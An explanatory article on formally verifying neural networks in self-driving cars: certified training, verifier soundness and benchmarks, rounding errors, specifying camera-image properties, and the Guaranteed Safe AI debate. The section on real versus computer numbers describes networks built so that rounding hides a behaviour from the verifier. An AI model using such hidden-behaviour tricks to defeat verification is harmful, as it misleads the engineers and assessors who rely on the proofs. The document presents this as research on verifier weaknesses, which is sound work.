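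The next image from a moving car will usually be outside this set. If the edge of a dark lorry against a bright sky shifts by one pixel, the brightness along that edge might jump from 50 to 200, a change of 150 steps when the proof allowed for two. Two benchmarks vary the camera's position or distort the image instead, which is closer to what happens on a road. Verifying each image as it arrives would avoid choosing images beforehand, but nine seconds is far too long for a camera that takes 30 images a second.

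The proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is right. For a test image, someone has supplied the correct label, so the verifier can check that the answer matches it throughout the set, but an image captured while driving has no label. If a network mistakes the shadow under a bridge for a lorry, a proof of local robustness would show that it makes the same mistake for every slightly different image of that shadow.

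### What certified training costs in accuracy

Engineers can use certified training to make a network easier to verify. At each step, the training program computes bounds on the network's scores that hold for every allowed change to a training image, usually by interval arithmetic because it is fast. Suppose the network correctly classifies an image of a car, scoring "car" 1.2 higher than "lorry". If the bounds on that difference across all allowed changes are −0.5 and 3, some change might make the network classify the car as a lorry. The program adjusts the weights until the lower bound is above zero, which proves that no allowed change to that image can make "lorry" score higher than "car".

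Interval bounds are loose, so this method also trains the network to withstand changes that can't happen, at some cost in accuracy. The method behind the next table, MTL-IBP, limits the cost by mixing two errors:

error = (1 − w) × error under attack + w × error at the worst bound

The error under attack is the network's error on the worst changed image a quick search can find. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much training favours provable robustness.

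Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
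| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proved that no allowed change alters the answer. A timeout means the verifier reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds.

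The verifier proved the network in the first row robust on 66.04 per cent of the images. If the network is also robust on every image where the verifier timed out, the figure rises to 72.62 per cent, so the real share lies between the two. For the wide network in the second row, the range is 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, which is broader because the verifier timed out more often. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

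When the allowed change is 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness scale, there are few timeouts, so a faster verifier would hardly help. The normal network classifies 57.19 per cent of the images correctly, but at most 36.83 per cent robustly. For at least one image in five, a change within this limit turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

Ordinary training reaches 95 per cent or more on CIFAR-10. Certified training thus gives up more than 11 percentage points of standard accuracy for robustness to changes of two brightness steps, and almost 38 points for eight. Recognising a car ahead may be easier than classifying a blurry picture of 32 by 32 pixels, so these figures don't transfer directly to the road. Still, a carmaker would have to ask whether a network with more proofs but more everyday errors is actually safer. (Randomised smoothing, a statistical alternative, works with larger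 networks but gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.)

The 2026 competition used 60 questions from these six networks, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to decide in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

### Spreading the work over several processors

Bound propagation normally keeps the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds in the memory of a single graphics processor. Most teams in 2026 chose machines with 24 gigabytes of this memory. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tried to remove the single-processor memory limit with two techniques for training very large networks.

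Tensor parallelism divides each large matrix between processors, which each do part of the calculation. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, two processors needed 13.5 gigabytes each, compared with 26.8 for a single processor. In deeper networks, an exact calculation would require a lot of communication between the processors, so the researchers used plain interval arithmetic for some of the intermediate bounds. This hardly changed the bounds for a two-layer network, but it moved them by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and by almost 800 for a six-layer network. The bounds were still sound, but they rarely prove anything when they are that loose.

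Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor holds half of the weights, collects the other half of a layer's weights just before using that layer, and then deletes the weights it collected. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

With branch and bound, this saving disappeared. One small test network has only 1.5 megabytes of weights, but the verifier used about 1,500 megabytes when it worked on 4,096 cases at a time. It used this much memory because α-CROWN chooses a separate slope for each neuron in each case and has to store them all. For a larger image network, the weights took up 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. They have so far tested only two processors, so the exact percentages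 are only a rough guide.

Adding hardware also has limited benefit, because each additional undecided neuron can double the number of cases. In the worst case, a thousand times as many processors would handle only about ten more neurons. Better algorithms can help more. In the 2025 report, the α,β-CROWN team describes a method that discards parts of the input set already proved safe, and says it cut the running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

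### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, but a deployed network uses numbers with a limited number of digits. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In this format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, losing the 1. The second line adds the same three numbers in a different order. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order depends on the processor, the compiler and the software library. The same network can therefore give slightly different answers on a developer's workstation and on the chip in a car.

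The verifier's arithmetic usually differs only slightly from the deployed network's, but researchers have published several examples of verified networks that fail because of the difference. Some researchers took ordinary image classifiers and looked for images for which the verifier could only just prove the property. They then found nearby images, still inside the input set, that the running network misclassified. Others built networks with a few extremely large weights, in which rounding turned a hidden behaviour on or off. The behaviour appeared in the deployed network but not in the verifier's calculation. In more recent examples, the effect depends on the order in which numbers are added, so a network can behave as proved on one machine and differently on another.

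For a network that nobody has tampered with, an engineer can allow for rounding by proving a little more than necessary. If a neuron adds 1,000 products whose sizes total 50, the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic is at most about

1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 50 = 0.003

whatever the order of additions. By following such errors through all the layers, the engineer gets a limit on the error in the final scores. If the proof shows that the correct class wins by more than this limit, the result also holds for the deployed network. This doesn't work for a network with huge weights, since the limit becomes huge as well, but the engineer at least finds out that there is a problem.

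The verifier's own arithmetic has rounding errors too. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up makes the bounds slightly wider but keeps them sound. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on an ordinary processor, but not for the faster ones on a graphics processor.

A stricter approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. A tool can translate each operation into logic on individual bits and pass the result to a solver, whose answer then applies to that exact program. This takes a lot of computation, because a single 32-bit multiplication becomes thousands of logical operations and even an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Abstract interpretation can also include rounding, as Astrée does for flight control code, but the bounds become wider. With either method, the proof holds only if the compiler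 does not change the order of operations afterwards.

Carmakers often convert a network to 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster on a small chip. The conversion slightly changes every weight, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the converted one, which needs its own proof.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but rounding complicates this check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by up to a small tolerance. The two-neuron network described earlier has an output y that never exceeds 2 when its inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the tolerance allows x1 = 1.00005 and x2 = 0, then y = 2.0001. One tool could prove that y ≤ 2 while another returned this input as a counterexample, and both would get full points.

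For 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed the rule so that the input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the input still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise a tool that claimed a proof. The organisers admit that their reference program also rounds, so very close cases are still decided by convention.

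A false "proved" is harder to expose, because the organisers can only catch it if another tool finds a counterexample. To address this, the α,β-CROWN team developed SoundnessBench and hid counterexamples in some of its networks. The team made them hard to find with the usual search, which starts from an image and repeatedly changes it slightly to make a wrong answer more likely. If a tool claims a proof where a counterexample is hidden, it must have a bug.

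The 2026 version has 60 questions. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, each taking at least 20 seconds, while SuperSimple, which relies on the usual search, found none. Five other tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, produced no more than the 14 proofs that α,β-CROWN found. α,β-CROWN also received one penalty, probably for an invalid counterexample, since no other tool answered that question. NeuralSAT received eight penalties. Agate received 955, which its author traces to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The published penalties don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are only a rough guide to soundness.

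Most benchmarks have no hidden counterexamples. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT received credit for all 200 proofs, at about one second each, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 123. The people who proposed this benchmark had removed nearly all images with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool that answered "proved" every time would probably have received the same score as ACT. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its transformer results may be a real advance, but they need confirmation before anyone relies on them.

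SobolBox shows the same weakness in the scoring more clearly. It tests many inputs, estimates the range of the outputs, and reports "UNSAT" if that range contains no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still counted 204 of them as correct, and they may well all be, although SobolBox didn't prove them.

A tool can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the specification. Until 2026, every team wrote its own program to read the competition's specification files, and the tools differed in what they accepted. The new version of the format has precise rules and shared programs for reading it.

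Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software from instructions. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for code that an AI system has largely written and that people may not have read line by line. This gives a new reason to ask whether a tool's proofs can be trusted. Vibecheck answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties, a better record than several tools that teams had developed over many years.

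That record is encouraging but can't replace a review. If developers judge AI-written code mainly by its benchmark score, a false proof raises the score as much as a real one unless another tool finds a counterexample. The code may also change faster than anyone can inspect it. Human programmers can cause both problems too, but AI coding makes it much easier to produce a verifier that nobody fully understands.

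### Proofs that another program can check

The remedy is for the verifier to write down its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. For the two-neuron network and the property y ≤ 2.5, such a certificate could consist of the three cases from branch and bound, each with a short calculation:

| Case | Bound on y | Conditions to add up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | ½x1 − ½x2 + 1 | ½ × (x1 ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
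| x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each bound follows from the network's weights, and that the multiplied conditions add up to the result. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the multipliers. The checker can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, even if the verifier uses rounded arithmetic. If a badly rounded multiplier spoils the calculation, the checker rejects the certificate, which at worst leaves the property unproved.

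A checker of this kind can be short enough for people to review in full, or even prove correct with a theorem prover. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, whether experts or an AI system wrote the verifier. The drawback is that certificates can be very large, because a hard proof can involve hundreds of thousands of cases and the certificate needs an entry for each one. The certificate also covers only the network file, not the chip, so the engineer still has to allow for rounding in the deployed network.

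Several research groups have built verifiers that produce certificates, but the competition doesn't yet require them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal. The annual competition for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logic formula can be true, has required certificates for about a decade.

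## What exactly should be proved about a camera image?

A certificate that passes every check still proves only the property in the specification file. For ACAS Xu, that property was a statement about feet and radians. For a camera, an engineer might want to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is within 50 metres. Let s be a scene, S the set of all scenes the car might meet, C(s) the image the camera takes of a scene, and N the network. The property is then

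N(C(s)) = "pedestrian" for every s ∈ S with a pedestrian within 50 metres

A verifier can't use this formula because it needs the images described as limits on pixel brightness, and nobody can write down which arrays of numbers show a pedestrian. A rule that decided this for any array would itself be a pedestrian detector, and a carmaker could install it instead of the network. Khlaaf and Ryan describe the same difficulty in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance for makers of autonomous vehicles. They write that tools such as Reluplex suit well-specified systems, which a programmer could also write in C, but they consider perception too unbounded to formalise in this way. ACAS Xu, with its lookup table, is well specified in this sense.

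Recognition has this problem because checking the answer is the same job as finding it. Some other hard tasks don't. For example, a good route can be hard to find, but anyone with a map can check that it avoids closed roads.

Even if engineers could list every possible scene, a network might not be able to satisfy a property that required the right answer for each one. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus can produce almost the same image as a real pedestrian, and no program can be right about both from that image alone. In practice, engineers replace the images of all possible scenes with a set that a verifier can handle, and the value of the proof depends on which real images that set contains.

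### Small changes to every pixel

The usual substitute starts from one image x and allows every brightness value to change by up to ε:

X = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

Researchers call this set a ball, although it is shaped like a box. Local robustness means that N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ in the ball. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) explain that this property dominates the field because it always has a clear meaning, whereas for images and text it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should do.

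The ball includes slight sensor noise and attacks that change each pixel imperceptibly, but it leaves out most of what happens on a road, such as an edge moving by one pixel. Khlaaf and Ryan add that the ball sizes in use are arbitrary, and that nobody can list all the images around which the answer ought to stay constant. They find it unclear what claim in a safety argument a proof about such a ball would support.

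Sensor noise could in principle justify a particular ε, but it doesn't set a sharp limit. Suppose the noise in each value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one brightness step. An error of more than five steps occurs about six times in ten million values. A camera with 8 million pixels and three colours delivers 24 million values per image, so if ε were five steps, about 14 values in a typical image would have errors larger than ε.

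### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A larger ball covers more noise, but at some size it also covers images with a different correct answer. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat and hood, with a brightness of 30, stands on an unlit road with a brightness of 22. The images with and without the pedestrian then differ by at most eight brightness steps at any pixel. If a verifier proves that the network answers "clear road" for every image within eight steps of the empty-road image, it has also proved that the network misses the pedestrian.

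The balls start to overlap when ε is half that distance. With ε = 4, the image halfway between the two images, with a brightness of 26 where the pedestrian stands, belongs to both balls, so no network can be proved to answer "clear road" throughout one and "pedestrian" throughout the other.

Researchers call this fault excessive invariance, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when it should change. They demonstrated it on handwritten digits by taking networks with certified robustness and altering digits within the certified distance until people read a different digit. The networks kept their original answers, as the proofs guaranteed. The researchers also found that training a network to resist small changes made this kind of error more common.

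In an earlier experiment, researchers used a reversible network, whose final numbers together determine the input image exactly. They kept the numbers that decide the class of one image and replaced the rest with those of a second image. The reconstructed picture showed the second image's object, but the network still gave the first image's class with the same confidence.

In standard test sets, images of different classes usually differ by much more than eight steps, so certified accuracy at 8/255 is rarely wrong for this reason. At night or in fog, however, low contrast makes camera images of different scenes more alike. A single ε for all images is therefore hard to defend. The same value may be too small to matter for a white lorry in sunshine but too large to be correct for a dark coat at night.

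### Patches and stickers

An attacker with a sticker changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the others alone. If P is a square of k by k pixels, the set is

X = {x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ outside P, x′ᵢ anywhere from 0 to 255 inside P, for any position of P}

A 5 by 5 pixel square can occupy 784 positions in a 32 by 32 image. A verifier can treat each position as a separate problem with 75 free values, but their wide ranges leave many neurons undecided.

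Changing the design of the detector makes the proof much easier. In one such design, the network classifies 32 vertical strips of the image separately. Each strip is four columns wide, with one starting at every column and the last few wrapping round to the left edge. Each strip's classification counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch five columns wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, it switches all eight votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. If "stop sign" wins by 26 votes to 6, its lead is 20, so no patch of that width can change the answer, whatever its pattern, height or position.

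This proof only requires counting votes, so it works for a network of any size. Accuracy is lower, however, because a strip contains much less information than the whole image.

The set includes every pattern that anyone could print, so it covers stickers better than the pixel ball does. It doesn't include two stickers in different places, or a sign half covered in snow. Like the pixel ball, the set can also be too large. A distant pedestrian may occupy fewer pixels than the patch, and if the patch covers the pedestrian completely, nothing in the image justifies the answer "pedestrian".

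### Brightness, rotation and camera motion

When the sun comes out, thousands of pixels change together. Two numbers can describe a simple version of this:

X = {a·x + b : 0.8 ≤ a ≤ 1.2, −20 ≤ b ≤ 20}

Here a changes the contrast and b changes the overall brightness, with results below 0 or above 255 cut off at those limits. Because x is a fixed image, the formula is linear in a and b. An engineer can add it to the front of the network as an extra layer, so the verifier has two inputs instead of thousands. A pixel ball wide enough to include the same brightening would let every pixel change independently, so it would include many more images that the network might get wrong. But the formula describes only uniform changes, while real dusk also brings headlights and long shadows.

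Rotation by an angle θ is harder because pixel values don't change linearly with θ. One approach divides the range of angles into narrow intervals and computes the lowest and highest value each pixel takes within each interval. The verifier then checks the box formed by these limits. The box contains every rotated image in the interval, but also many impossible ones in which different pixels take their values from different angles.

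MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, applies this idea to a moving camera. According to its designers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the images come from dense three-dimensional point clouds of indoor scenes, from which a program can compute what a camera would record at any position. The networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes. Each specification gives the lowest and highest value each pixel takes while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another.

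The shifts are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves one metre between images if its camera takes 30 a second. Covering that metre with intervals this size would take 50,000 proofs. Covering a one-degree turn would take another 2,000, and covering every combination of the two would take 100 million.

A wider shift would need fewer proofs, but the box would become looser. When an object's edge crosses a pixel, the pixel's value jumps from the object's colour to the background's, so the box includes both colours and everything between. If this happens at 100 pixels, the box includes every combination of their values, although the real camera could produce only a single sequence of images.

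Camera motion is still the most realistic of these sets, because its limits are in metres and degrees, which a roboticist can compare with how much a camera mount vibrates. But the set covers only what the point cloud contains, so none of its images include a person who walks into the room after the scan.

### Images from a generative model

Nobody has a short formula for rain on a windscreen, but a network can learn to imitate it from examples. A generative model G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered image. The input set is then

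X = {G(x, z) : z within a distance r of a central value m}

The Marabou verifier's team proposed a benchmark of this kind for handwritten digits. According to Ladner and colleagues, the generator learns to slant digits, another network supplies the central value for each image, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier as a single network. That network has 792 inputs. A standard digit image has 784 pixels, all fixed here, so apparently eight inputs vary.

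Slanting is a convenient test because it has an exact formula, which shifts each row of pixels in proportion to its height in the image. An engineer could therefore use the formula to check how well the generator imitates slanting, but would have no such formula for rain.

Another benchmark comes closer to automatic braking. Its generator draws the view of a vehicle ahead from a distance d and four numbers for the surroundings. A second network, P, estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier tries to prove that

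|P(G(d, z)) − d| ≤ t

for a small range of d and z and a tolerance t. The property has only five inputs, even though the combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. It is also a property that a braking engineer would care about, because a limit on the error in distance can feed into a calculation of stopping distance.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw. These are all meant to contain a vehicle, so the proof can't rule out phantom braking on a clear road. The generator may also draw a vehicle at 30 metres when it should be at 40, and the proof would then fail a network that correctly estimates 30 and pass one that wrongly estimates 40. In this benchmark P belongs to the discriminator, which trained against the generator on the same data, so the two could easily share such an error. Closed-loop proofs use generators the same way and have the same weakness.

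### Rules that compare answers

Some properties don't need a starting image at all. A monotonicity rule states that when an input moves in one direction, the output must not move in the wrong one. For a braking network with distance d and closing speed v, it could be

if d₁ ≤ d₂, then N(d₁, v) ≥ N(d₂, v)

so that a nearer obstacle never causes weaker braking. An if-then rule sets limits on the output for a range of inputs, like the earlier requirement of at least 6 m/s² of braking at short distances. The two kinds complement each other. A network that never brakes satisfies the monotonicity rule perfectly, but it fails the if-then rule.

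Collins Aerospace proposed both monotonicity and if-then questions for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. These networks read 400 to 800 sensor readings taken over time. The monotonicity questions shift the readings by 5 to 20 per cent from a recorded example, so even here the rule applies only near known data. The if-then questions concern whether the estimate stays in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges.

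Engineers can justify such rules from physics. For example, a worn bearing doesn't repair itself. The rules are hard to apply to camera images because no single pixel measures something like wear or distance, and a brighter pixel in row 200 doesn't by itself indicate more or less danger. "A nearer pedestrian never causes weaker braking" is a sensible rule about scenes, but applying it to images again requires a model of the camera or a generator.

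### Why a declared domain is not an input set

A carmaker already has to declare an operational design domain, and some of the declared conditions can help define the input set. Suppose the declaration allows motorways, daylight, dry weather and speeds up to 130 km/h. The maximum speed translates directly into v ≤ 36.1 m/s, and daylight could become a minimum light-meter reading.

Neither of these limits any pixel. In daylight, a white lorry or a black one may fill the middle of the image, so a pixel there can take almost any value from 0 to 255. Setting such limits for every pixel would give a box that contains nearly all possible images, including ones that no road could produce. The declaration restricts scenes and leaves open everything it doesn't mention, such as the load on a trailer or the pattern on a coat.

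A description such as "roads with standard traffic signs" would cover Germany, Belgium and China, though a network's accuracy can differ widely between them. The most accurate traffic-sign network in the 2026 competition learned from German images and gets 96 per cent of German test signs right. Ladner and colleagues report that it gets only 88.17 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent of Chinese signs right, even though they tested only the types of sign that each country shares with Germany.

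Engineers can turn a declaration into an input set by building a simulator. They choose parameters such as distance, sun height and fog density, add a catalogue of vehicles and clothing, and give each parameter a range. The ranges define S, and the program that draws the images is C. This gives a precise set for the simulator, but a proof over it does not cover a real coat missing from the catalogue.

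### Languages for richer properties

Even when engineers know what they want to prove, they may be unable to express it in a form a verifier accepts. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification format, allowed only linear limits on the inputs and outputs of one network. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 6,144 such limits, two for each brightness value, which makes a specification tedious to write and even harder to review.

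Developers worked around these restrictions by building parts of the specification into the network. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, the permitted output depended on the input, which the format couldn't express. The designers added a connection that copied the inputs to the output, and another layer to do the comparison. This works, but a mistake in such a layer is a mistake in the specification, and reviewers are unlikely to look for it there.

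VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Monotonicity is a property of the last kind because it compares two runs. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track has a version in the new format. Four benchmarks in the extended track exist only in that format, including one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu and one on adaptive cruise control. The tools handled most of the new files and used the old version when a file contained features they didn't support.

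CAISAR, from CEA-List, the institute behind PyRAT, works at a higher level. An engineer writes a property in a language close to ordinary mathematics, and the platform translates it for nine existing verifiers. One example from Alberti and colleagues requires two networks to differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs between 0 and 1:

|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ 0.125

An engineer could use this after converting a braking network to 8-bit numbers. If an earlier proof limits the original network to 1.8 m/s² on a clear road, the converted one can't exceed 1.925 m/s². CAISAR joins the two networks into one and adds a layer that subtracts one output from the other, so an ordinary verifier can check the result. Interval arithmetic would give loose bounds here because it treats the two outputs as unrelated, even when the networks are identical. Zonotopes preserve the relationship between the outputs, and PyRAT's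 developers say this is why their tool can handle the new properties.

Alberti and colleagues also try to close what they call the embedding gap, the difference between the input an engineer has in mind and the numbers that enter the network. Programs usually rescale an image first, for example by

z = (x/255 − 0.5) / 0.25

Suppose an engineer wants to allow changes of two brightness steps and writes 2/255, about 0.0078, as the limit on z. After rescaling, two steps correspond to 0.031, so the limit allows only half a step. Digital images have whole-numbered brightness values, so the proof covers only the original image. The verifier would still correctly report the property as proved. In CAISAR, the engineer can include the rescaling in the specification, where a reviewer can check it.

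These languages make properties easier to state and review, but they don't define "pedestrian". A specification that uses the word still has to rely on a list of images, a simulator or another network to define it.

### The dispute over specifying the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proof from components to the effects of AI systems on the world. It argues that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. These correspond roughly to the environment E, the property Φ and the verifier of ordinary formal methods, but the proposal is more ambitious because the world model has to cover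 every future effect relevant to safety.

The proposal grades world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. One suggestion is to use level 5 for sensors and lower levels for people. Taken literally, that would mean proving that a property holds whatever a sensor sends. Such a proof is possible for a system that takes the median of three sensors, but not for one that relies on a single camera, because an image that could be anything gives no information about the road.

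Safety specifications have a similar scale. At level 4, a formula in logic contains learned parts that connect human concepts to physical states. For a car, the formula might be "if pedestrian(s), then brake", where pedestrian(s) is a trained network. An engineer can write this specification today, but a proof would show only that the car brakes whenever that network detects a pedestrian. If that network and the car's own learned from similar data, both may miss the same wheelchair user.

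Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A camera taking 30 images a second goes through 108,000 steps in an hour, so with ε at one in a million, the guarantee for that hour is only about 90 per cent. To keep the risk below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹³ per image. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

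Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A guarantee would therefore concern a simplified model, probably over short periods, and would require detailed measurements of the starting state. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, where formal methods checked that the software would run without internal errors but did not prove that the lander would reach the ground safely or that no transistor would fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world.

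Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be sound but not exact. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Such a model also needs less information about the starting state. Dickson had accused supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that the specification may contain probabilities, so the guarantee can be a limit on risk.

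Ammann is right about the logic. The bound on the median of three sensors is a guarantee of this kind, and it requires no prediction of what the faulty sensor will do. But a sound model also has to exclude enough to be useful. One reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". That dismissal seems too sweeping for a metro or a power grid, but the reader has the better case so far for camera images, because nobody has described a set that certainly contains every image of a pedestrian and is much smaller than the set of all images.

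The harm from a cautious model also depends on what happens when the system refuses to act. Ammann gives the example of a check on manufactured DNA that would block any sequence that might help a virus enter a human cell. It would also block some useful gene therapies, which would be a nuisance but not an immediate danger. In a car, the same caution would cause phantom braking.

Ammann also limits the proposal to fields with solid scientific understanding and without chaotic behaviour. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Street scenes seem to fall between these two cases. The optics of a camera are well understood, so a good model of C is within reach, at least for simple scenes. But S, the inventory of everything that might appear in front of the lens, is missing, and in that respect a street is more like language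 than a power grid.

Supporters expect AI to do much of the work. Ammann pointed to theorem-proving programs whose success rate on a set of mathematical problems had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and AI systems have improved much further since. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help as much with models and specifications. For perception, developments up to 2026 fit his doubt fairly well. An AI system wrote most of a verifier that came second in the competition, while the image benchmarks still use pixel balls, minute camera movements and generators. This is weak evidence about what AI could do, though, because most of the benchmarks were a few years old and were not designed to test this.

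Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, argues that makers of self-driving cars should provide machine-checkable certificates based on formal models at every level, from the chip to the effects on society. Such models exist for many of the lower levels, including chips and operating systems, and proofs at those levels are valuable regardless of who is right about the upper levels.

In 2017, Seshia and colleagues had suggested that it might be unnecessary to specify the learned component at all. An engineer could instead specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This property can be defined without referring to pixels or pedestrians. For the learned component, they considered a "likely" specification inferred from its behaviour good enough for testing. A proof about the vehicle needs more, because the car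 can keep its distance only if the network's estimates are accurate enough. Somebody still has to state and justify a bound on their error.

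## Can the whole loop from camera to vehicle be verified?

A perception contract states how the perception system's estimate of the world relates to the world's true state. The simplest kind is a bound on the error of a network's estimates. Given such a contract, an engineer can try to prove that the vehicle stays safe without requiring the network to read every image correctly. The proof has to cover the whole loop, in which the camera takes an image, the network estimates where things are, the controller brakes or steers, the vehicle moves, and the next image shows the scene from a new position.

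### A contract for braking

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Its brakes respond 0.5 seconds after the command and then slow the car at 5 m/s². The car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before the brakes respond and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so it needs 50 m to stop.

With d for the true distance and d̂ for the network's estimate, the contract is

|d̂ − d| ≤ 4 m

and the controller brakes as soon as d̂ is 54 m or less. By the time the true distance has fallen to 50 m, the estimate can't be above 54 m, so the car always brakes in time. It also never brakes for this obstacle at more than 58 m, so it stops at most 8 m short. (If the camera takes 30 images a second, the car moves 0.67 m between images, so a careful engineer would brake at 54.7 m.)

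The car would still stop in time even if the network were wrong by 3 m in every image. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, "You don't need perfect perception."

The contract does not prevent needless braking, however. On a clear road there is no obstacle and so no true distance d, and a network could report a lorry at 30 m without violating the inequality. Preventing that takes a second contract, for example:

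if the road is clear for 100 m, then d̂ > 54 m

Here a network that detects nothing counts as reporting a very large distance. One false detection in months of driving would break this contract. An engineer might therefore use a weaker contract, in which false detections never occur in three successive images, and let the controller brake only after three short estimates in a row. The braking threshold must then rise to 56 m, which allows 4 m for the error, 0.67 m for the wait until the next image and 1.33 m for the two images after that. This works for random, momentary false detections, but it may not help with the shadow under a bridge, which can look like a lorry in dozens of successive images.

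### What tools can prove when the controller knows the state

For one car braking in a straight line, a few lines of algebra are enough to show that the contract keeps the car safe. Steering and flight need tools that compute reachable sets, as some network verifiers do, but for the whole vehicle over time. Such a tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the controller can give in those states, computes every state the vehicle can reach before the next command, and repeats.

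*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of such tools in an annual friendly competition. It covers four tools and 12 benchmarks in which a neural network controls a moving system. The networks receive positions, speeds and angles directly, not images. They have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

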